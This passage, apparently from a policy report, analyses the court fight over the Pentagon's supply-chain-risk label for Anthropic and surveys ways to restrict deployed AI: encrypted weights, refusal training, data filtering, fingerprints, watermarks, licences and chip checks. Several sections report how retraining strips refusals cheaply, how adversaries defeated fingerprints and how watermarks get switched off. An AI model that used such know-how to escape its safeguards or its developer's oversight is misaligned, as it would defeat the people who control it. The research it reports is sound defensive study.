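Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts. Congress passed it in 2010 out of fear that someone might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

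Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit's majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic had argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that the whole definition of a supply chain risk concerned bad motives, but the majority replied that people can manipulate something without meaning harm. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered only "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

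The differences between the two laws support this reading. Congress wrote "an adversary" in one and "any person" in the other, and courts usually assume that different words have different meanings. The majority could therefore say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the reading is very broad. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Every software company does that to its own product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

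If the definition covers nearly every supplier, any limit on the Secretary's power has to come from the law's other requirements. He must find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 has the same requirements, and Lin found no evidence that the department had seriously considered an alternative. It could, for example, have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems. But the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's findings under § 4713, so these requirements may not restrain a future Secretary much.

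### Control before and after delivery

The two courts also gave different weight to Anthropic's lack of access. On 17 March, Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of new versions. The government later conceded that Anthropic could not disrupt a model already in use, but argued that the company might "poison" a replacement.

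Lin thought the department could deal with this. The department tests each new version and decides when to install it, and gave no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that only the department's distrust distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit's majority required less. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the court relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court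 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

It is reasonable to worry that a model could pass every test and still refuse an unusual order. Testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model will receive in use, and they cannot simply read its behavior from its weights. But this is equally true of models from companies that accept every lawful use. Excluding Anthropic removes one developer's deliberate restrictions but leaves the department with the same basic uncertainty about the replacement.

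The courts described the question about the Maduro operation differently. The D.C. Circuit described it as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use, and said it left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin described it as a single comment to a supplier, after which Anthropic took no action. A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model has few ways to find out other than asking, and it has a reason to stop asking if its questions can later count as evidence of unreliability.

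### Retaliation or a refused contract term

The courts' free-speech rulings are harder to reconcile than their readings of the two laws. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but the government can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Anthropic had rejected the terms and criticised them in public, so the courts had to decide which had led to its exclusion.

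Lin pointed first to the government's words. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth accused it of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The timing also looked suspicious, because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years by then, and during that time the department had given it a top secret facility clearance and praised its work.

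Officials also acted as though they trusted the company. They considered forcing it to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with it on a new model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential. The order of events partly supports this, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost its position only after it rejected "all lawful uses". But the government told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion. If she was right, the refused term can't be the whole explanation.

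The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin's case included Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, which the government admitted no statute authorised. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713, which covers the department's own systems and contractors' work for it. That narrower exclusion looks less like punishment than a government-wide boycott does, even though both came from the same dispute.

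### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary presumably omits the word "not", because that argument would have supported the majority.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objected that Hegseth had excluded it without first giving it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The law allows him to delay both for an urgent national security reason. According to the petition, the majority called any procedural failings harmless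 because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is odd, because the more determined an official was to exclude a supplier, the less he would need to listen to it.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. It had not announced a decision by 20 November.

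Until it does, the exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to check their government work for direct and indirect uses of Claude. A contractor might need to find out, for instance, whether a supplier's software sends requests to Claude. The article also warns that the department could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

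### Who should decide on lawful military uses

The department's practical argument is that commanders must know in advance what their tools will do. An officer who plans an operation around an AI model needs it to work when the operation begins, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

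Vague terms add to this uncertainty. Suppose a warship's defences use a model to identify incoming missiles and fire at them without waiting for a person. The department might call this ordinary self-defence, while a developer might call it autonomous warfare if one of the targets turned out to be a crewed aircraft. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception, but a ship under missile attack would not have time to call.

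The department also objects on democratic grounds. Elected politicians make the laws on war and surveillance, courts interpret them, and voters can remove the politicians, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, the military's powers would also depend on whose software it happened to use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions.

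The department denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If that was true, Anthropic's restrictions would have made little practical difference to the department, and the two sides disagreed mainly about who had the right to set them.

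Anthropic's case rests partly on technical knowledge. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing its military expertise. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Aircraft makers similarly tell air forces how much weight a plane can carry, and this is not considered a veto. The comparison fits surveillance less well because Anthropic's objections there went beyond the risk of errors.

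Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person that no analyst would have time to combine, but a model could combine them for millions of people. Each step might be lawful even though Congress had never considered the result. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the agency's own lawyers would normally be the first to judge what the law allows, and the public might never see their reasoning.

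Anthropic could also say that it was only declining to sell something. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin noted that the department was free to choose one. Companies turn down government work for many reasons, and democracies do not normally require them to accept it.

Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" implies. It could not see or stop a forbidden use, and the department could have tested the model for unwanted refusals before relying on it. The restrictions still mattered, because a department that takes its contracts seriously would have told its officers to obey them. The department's long effort to remove the two prohibitions suggests that it expected to be bound by them. Purely contractual limits work best on customers that take contracts seriously and do little to restrain one that is willing to break them secretly.

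The department's need for certainty is a good reason not to buy Claude, and perhaps to keep it out of contractors' weapons. But it does not justify requiring a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude for its accounts, as Hegseth's announcement of 27 February did. Anthropic's position was weakest on exceptions. It could have agreed to them in writing for cases such as missile defence, so that nobody had to call the company during an attack.

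### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the company keeps several technical safeguards. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It runs its own safety system, including classifiers that check how people use the models, and OpenAI employees with security clearances take part in the work.

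The agreement's original limits on weapons and surveillance relied heavily on existing law and department policy. For example, the agreement barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, so a change in policy could change what the clause prohibits. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that the two sides had added a clearer ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

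In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Yet if OpenAI's description is accurate, it kept more operational control than Anthropic had. OpenAI accepted broader uses, but it can run checks on the service and has staff close to the work who might notice a forbidden project. Although Anthropic's prohibitions were firm, it could not see whether the department obeyed them and would have learned of such a project only from press reports.

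The value of this monitoring depends on what OpenAI may do with what it learns. Suppose a classifier flags a search through Americans' location records and the department's lawyers say the search is lawful. OpenAI could block it and risk breaking its promise to allow lawful uses, or let it continue. Cleared employees may also be unable to tell colleagues or the public what they saw, because the work is classified.

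Google appears to have kept less control. Press reports in April 2026 said it had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it also says Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google could therefore cite the statement of intent to object to misuse, but probably could not use it to stop the misuse.

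| Supplier | Position on lawful uses | Technical control kept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under Claude Gov | Two firm prohibitions | Training before delivery only | Cannot see or stop a breach |
| OpenAI, by its own account | All lawful purposes, with limits tied partly to law and policy | Cloud delivery, its own classifiers and cleared staff | May have no right to block a use that the department calls lawful |
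| Google, according to press reports | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of intended uses | Safety filters, which it must help adjust on request | No veto over lawful decisions |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes OpenAI's safeguards less secure than they look. A classifier that blocks a request changes how a model works at least as directly as training does, so it could also count as manipulation under § 4713. OpenAI is in a better position than Anthropic because it accepted the department's terms. But if its classifiers later blocked a request the department considered lawful and necessary, Hegseth could try to exclude the company under the same law.

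## Restrictions built into or attached to model weights

Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivering it, so any restriction that didn't depend on the Pentagon's co-operation had to be built into the model beforehand. Developers have four main ways to restrict a model that a customer runs. They can encrypt the weights and control the key, train the model to refuse requests or to lack certain knowledge, mark copies to trace them, or attach a licence.

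| Method | What it prevents | What it reveals | What it needs from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Copying or retraining the model, or running it without a key | That an approved program is running on approved hardware | Suitable chips and, for renewal, a connection or regular deliveries |
| Trained refusals and missing knowledge | Some harmful answers, until someone retrains the model | Nothing | Leaving the model unaltered |
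| Fingerprints and watermarks | Nothing | Where a copy or a text came from | Access to the suspect copy or its output |
| Licences | Nothing directly | Only what they oblige the customer to report | Willingness to obey the terms and pass them on |

### Encrypted weights

A developer can deliver a model encrypted and let the customer's machine decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment. Nvidia publishes such a reference design for companies that want to run a leading model without sending their data to its developer. The customer keeps control of its data, and the developer keeps control of the weights even though they are on the customer's machine.

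The developer first builds the program that will run the model and writes a policy listing the software and hardware it approves. When the customer starts the program, the machine sends signed evidence of its state to a key-release service. The security company Fortanix sells such a service, which checks the main processor and the AI chip together. If the service finds bad firmware or an unsigned program, it withholds the key and the model cannot run. If the evidence matches the policy, the key goes straight into protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes much the same sequence. The customer can then send prompts and read the answers without the developer seeing either.

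Customers can already buy models delivered this way. According to Fortanix, ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices, uses Fortanix's software on Nvidia hardware to let organisations in government, healthcare and finance run its models on their own servers. The customer needs an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell chip and an Intel or AMD processor with similar protections.

Encryption prevents copying and also protects other safeguards, because a customer that cannot read or change the weights cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals.

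Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels and a compromised key-service administrator from the design's protections. The design also leaves logs under the customer's control, so the developer is no more likely to discover misuse than before. Attestation identifies the chip, but determining which country it is in requires a separate location check.

Encryption can still strengthen deterrence by raising L, the customer's loss from a cut-off, because a customer caught misusing the model could lose the ability to run it. The key must expire for this to work, because a program that has already decrypted the weights could otherwise keep running until someone restarts the machine.

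A developer can write the program that runs the model so that it stops and erases the decrypted weights unless it receives a new signed permission at set intervals. If each permission lasts 30 days, and the developer learns of misuse at a random point in that period and refuses to renew, the customer can continue for another 15 days on average. A one-day permission would end the misuse sooner, but a day-long network fault would then also stop honest customers' work.

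Renewal is a much weaker restriction at an air-gapped site. Someone has to carry the machine's evidence out and bring the new permission in, so the two sides would probably agree on long intervals. If a permission lasts a year, a customer caught misusing the model can continue for six months on average. The program also has to check the date, and without a network it may have to rely on a clock that the customer can set back.

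The key service may have to be on the site too. Fortanix sells its key manager either as an online service or for installation on the customer's premises, where the customer's staff might run it. A government customer could then order its staff to keep issuing keys. Also, until someone brings an isolated service an update about newly discovered flaws in protected chips, it may keep approving machines that are no longer secure.

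The customers most likely to need an air gap are also likely to refuse a key that expires. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could shut Claude off, and an expiring key would have given Anthropic that power.

Developers can also keep part of a model on their own server, so that the customer's part does not work alone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, discuss this as a possible step before a full open release. Splitting a model this way requires a constant connection and slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. They also consider running a model on inputs that stay encrypted throughout, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

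### Trained refusals that survive modification

A developer that hands over readable weights has to rely on the model's training to restrict its use. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Researchers test a safeguard's durability by measuring how much retraining it withstands, counted in either steps (small adjustments to the weights) or tokens (word fragments in the training text).

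Refusal training did badly in early tests. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote that existing safeguards broke down after a handful of retraining steps. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attempt fails. They tested it against up to 26 attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of retraining steps.

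In December 2024, Qi and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* against relying too heavily on such methods. They found that TAR resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison, *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied. For each model and attack, they looked for the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability.

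Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on a test of general ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood attacks at full strength. Some helped against a weakened attack, including Booster, which cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model.

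Retraining for harmless purposes also weakened refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could therefore remove some of the developer's safeguards without meaning to. Most of these tests used models with at most 8 billion weights, but the two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as vulnerable.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often claim resistance to retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. The results differ partly because a tester needs to find only one attack that works, out of all those the developer has to anticipate. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious retraining before release.

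### Models that never learned

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. Another version sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

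The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after training. But the models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second kind of safeguard reduced this problem, though no combination they tested withstood every attack.

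Two papers from 2026 tried to improve on this, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, which had been in doubt because a model might need to understand a topic to recognise it.

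Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further in November by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With about a billion weights, the resulting model needed 20 times as much retraining as a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because released models are much larger.

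In absolute terms, however, the amount of retraining was tiny. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model caught up after about 2.1 million tokens, around 0.01% of its original training text. Their filtered model needed only 0.1 million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining. The models differed in size and subject, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues used questions about biology. The number of tokens a safeguard survives therefore means little without knowing how it was tested.

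Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They also filtered viruses out of the training data for specialised biology models. Restoring the lost ability cost more for larger models, but no more than about $80 in computing time.

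The cost of removing a safeguard, C, can be added to the deterrence condition:

p × L + C ≥ G

In the earlier invented example, misuse was worth $50 million to the customer, so a C of $100, or even $100,000, makes almost no difference. The safeguard is more useful against people who lack the data or skills to retrain a model, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data would be. A government or a large company could get both the data and the skills.

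Better methods may make safeguards harder to remove, but probably only up to a point. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an attacker with enough money and expertise can defeat one broad class of safeguards, those that slow harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Filtering knowledge out of training data also suits only some usage restrictions. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science, but it is less clear whether it can separate closely linked abilities such as attacking and defending computers. Mass surveillance relies on ordinary abilities such as transcription and translation, so there is hardly anything to filter out.

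Government customers may object to a restriction because it lasts, since the D.C. Circuit treats training a model to refuse as a form of manipulation. Other customers can choose a different model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. If one developer leaves an ability out of its open model, another developer may release a model with that ability within months.

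### Fingerprints and watermarks

A developer that cannot prevent misuse may still want to know whose copy was involved. A fingerprint identifies a model, and a watermark is a hidden signal placed in a model or its output. If a developer puts a slightly different mark in each customer's copy, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer that received it. In the earlier reseller example, such a mark could show that a foreign partner's copy came from the security firm.

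A developer can plant a fingerprint by training its model to give particular answers to secret questions. It then asks a suspect model the same questions. Suppose the developer plants 20 answers, and an unrelated model would give each of them by chance 1% of the time. If the developer counts five or more planted answers as a match, it will wrongly accuse an unrelated model less than twice in a million tests, provided the answers are independent.

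The threshold also determines how much damage the fingerprint can survive. If retraining erases half the planted answers at random, a copy will still give the five needed to meet the threshold 99% of the time. If only a tenth survive, the developer will recognise the copy just 4% of the time. The developer could catch more copies by lowering the threshold, but would then accuse more innocent users.

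Other fingerprints come from the weights themselves. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) calculates one from mathematical properties of the weights that change little when someone modifies the model. It reports far fewer false matches than earlier methods, and good results after retraining, removing some of the weights or storing them less precisely. But the developer needs the suspect weights to run the test, and these are easy to get if a copy appears on a public website but nearly impossible to get if the copy is inside a ministry.

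Developers also have to guard against false claims of ownership. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses how, with some methods, a dishonest company can claim someone else's model by constructing a test that the model already happens to pass. *iSeal* (2025) ties a planted fingerprint to a secret key so that outsiders cannot trigger it by guessing. A court would probably want evidence that the developer registered its fingerprint before the dispute began.

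Fingerprints do much worse against a customer that is trying to hide. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest company running a stolen model and attacked ten recently proposed fingerprints. They defeated all ten while keeping the model useful to its users. Survival rates measured after ordinary retraining are therefore a poor guide to whether a fingerprint would survive in the hands of a government that knows about it.

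Watermarks in a model's output can help when an enforcer has no access to the model. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves, and the software nudges the model towards one half. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. Only about one in 70,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance, so a count that high would strongly suggest a watermark.

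False matches become more likely as a developer checks more marks or more texts. If a developer gives each of 100 customers its own rule and checks a text against all 100 rules, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 1 in 700. If it scanned a million ordinary texts for a single customer's mark, it would expect about 14 false matches, so it would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

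The watermark also has to be present in the output. Casper and colleagues point out that watermarks added while a model generates text depend on special software, which someone with open weights can simply switch off. Watermarks trained into the weights are harder to remove. Encrypted weights would also help, because the customer could run only the developer's approved program.

Even a conclusive match shows only that a copy or a text came from a particular model, or perhaps from a particular customer's copy. It does not show that the use was forbidden, since a watermarked list of names might come from an illegal search of phone records or from a conference organiser. It also does not stop anyone from using the model, and the developer may never see texts produced on a classified system.

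A fingerprint match mainly helps tie misuse to a customer. In the earlier example, where four equally likely steps together gave a p of 25%, a fingerprint that made this step certain would raise p only to about 35%.

### Licences on open-weight models

When anyone can download a model, its licence is often the only usage restriction the developer can still invoke. The main types of licence differ in what they forbid and in what they require of people who redistribute the model.

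| Licence | Limits on use | Duties when passing the model on |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama licence | A list of banned uses; companies with more than 700 million monthly users also need separate permission | Include a copy of the licence |
| Responsible AI licences (RAIL) | A list of banned uses, which may include surveillance and disinformation | Bind the next user to at least the same limits |
| Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the licence text and copyright notices |

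Permissive licences omit usage restrictions by design. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that restrict use in a specific field of activity, so a developer that wants to ban surveillance has to use another kind of licence. In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined. Another 17.8% had custom licences with acceptable use terms, and 3.4% were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate use policy.

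A customer that dislikes one developer's restrictions can therefore choose from many other models. Even so, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reported that models under licences with acceptable use policies had been gaining share of downloads.

Restrictions often disappear as people adapt models and build them into software. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, one adapted from the other. The licence changed in about 15% of pairs (roughly 48,000), mostly to looser terms. For example, Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version to include the agreement, but when adapted versions had a different licence label, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

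More restrictions disappear when developers use a model in an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from training data to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers kept licences written specifically for AI, including RAIL and Llama licences, in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a recognised licence, 314 did not keep StarCoder's licence.

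The researchers compared labels, so their finding does not mean that 314 developers broke the rules. The label on an application may cover only the programmer's own code. If the application downloads StarCoder from its official page, the original licence may still apply to the model. But someone who sees only the application's label will not learn that some uses are forbidden, so a company could build a surveillance product on the application without having seen the ban.

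Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that people often neglect even the simple duties in permissive licences. About 96% of the permissively labelled models it examined lacked the required licence text. Among applications using models that did have the proper text and copyright notice, fewer than 6% kept the notice. Software that warned programmers about a model's restrictions could help those who want to comply but would not stop deliberate violations.

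### The military use of Llama

The best-known breach of an open-weight licence involved China's military, which Meta never meant to supply. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted Llama 2 13B, an early version of Meta's model, into a tool called ChatBIT.

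ChatBIT was designed to converse and answer questions in the military field. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* reports that it performed about 90% as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 in the researchers' own tests. A paper describing an experimental tool does not establish that the army used it in operations.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, weapons development and content meant to promote violence. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", according to Daily Maverick (2024). Daily Maverick also reported that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms because its models were public.

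Meta also played down the case, calling the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI, according to the version in the Ghanaian Times. This may be a fair point about the military balance, but it also implies that losing access to Llama would have done the PLA little harm. If so, L was small, and the threat of a cut-off would have been a weak deterrent even if Meta had been able to carry it out.

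The misuse became public because the researchers published their work. A military that kept its work secret could have done the same without Meta or Reuters finding out. In the same month as the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and contractors working on national security. The original ban had probably affected those contractors, who had reason to respect Meta's licence, more than it affected the PLA. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge.

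Suing the academy would have been difficult. Meta probably had only a contract claim, with little financial loss to prove because it had given the model away. A US court also has no practical way to make the PLA delete a file.

Even against easier opponents, responsible-use terms were apparently untested in court in 2025. Courts do enforce other parts of open-source licences. For example, Jewitt, Li and colleagues report that a court in Milan held that a company lost its permission to use software when it broke the terms of an older BSD licence, so selling the software infringed copyright. BSD licences require users to keep notices and give credit, but do not restrict what the software is used for.

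## Checking and limiting chips after sale

Chips are easier to restrict after sale than model weights in one respect, because nobody can copy them. A leaked model can be running in a thousand places within a day, but a chip is in only one place at a time, needs a lot of electricity and will be outdated within a few years. Recent data-centre chips also hold a secret key that lets them prove their identity to a remote computer. Sellers could build several kinds of control on that key, but so far they mostly rely on contracts, visits and the customer's wish to buy more.

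The table runs from the least intrusive method to the most intrusive.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold support and supply | The seller refuses new orders, repairs or updates | In use | Installed chips keep running |
| Inspect | Someone visits and checks which chips are there | In use, but needs many staff | Chips can leave after the visit |
| Verify location | A server times a signed reply from the chip | Demonstrated on existing chips | Reveals nothing about use |
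| Require an operating licence | The chip stops unless it receives a new permission | Designs only; new firmware might be enough for a basic version | A fault can stop honest customers' work |
| Limit workloads | The chip refuses some kinds or sizes of job | Simple limits exist; robust ones need new hardware | The chip cannot judge a job's purpose |
| Disable remotely | The seller sends a command that turns the chip off | Common in phones; Nvidia says its chips lack it | The owner can block the command |

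### Supply and inspections

A sale exhausts a chipmaker's patent rights in the chip, so afterwards it can rely on little more than its contract and the customer's need for more chips, which can be strong. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress over smuggling, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia said his company would certainly adopt the software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips.

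Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Presumably the customer would get no more chips but could keep using those it had. A seller can also stop supplying a whole region, though this affects honest buyers as much as smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the new US rule on remote access.

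Withholding support works best on machines that need constant maintenance, such as the scanners that the Dutch company ASML sells to chip factories. A bill now before Congress would require companies like ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted equipment, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported in December 2026. An AI chip needs much less maintenance. Its owner can run it for years with an old driver and buy spare parts from someone else.

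Nvidia also visits customers to check that its chips are still where they should be. An inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a customer has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips, checking 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). The customer must not influence which numbers are chosen, and each chip should sign a message to prove its identity, because a serial number sticker could be put on a dummy chip.

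Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues for random or very short-notice visits like those in nuclear inspections, because a buyer with enough warning can move incriminating objects off the site. A buyer could also borrow chips back for the inspection. Even a surprise visit shows only where the chips are on that day, so with yearly visits, missing chips could go unnoticed for months.

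More frequent visits would cost money that the US government has not provided. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, as sorely underfunded.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its seller or exporter says it is. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals often fail to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message.

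A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. The number has to be new each time, or the owner could record a reply and play it back later from somewhere else.

Nothing travels faster than light, and light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

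d = 200 km × t / 2

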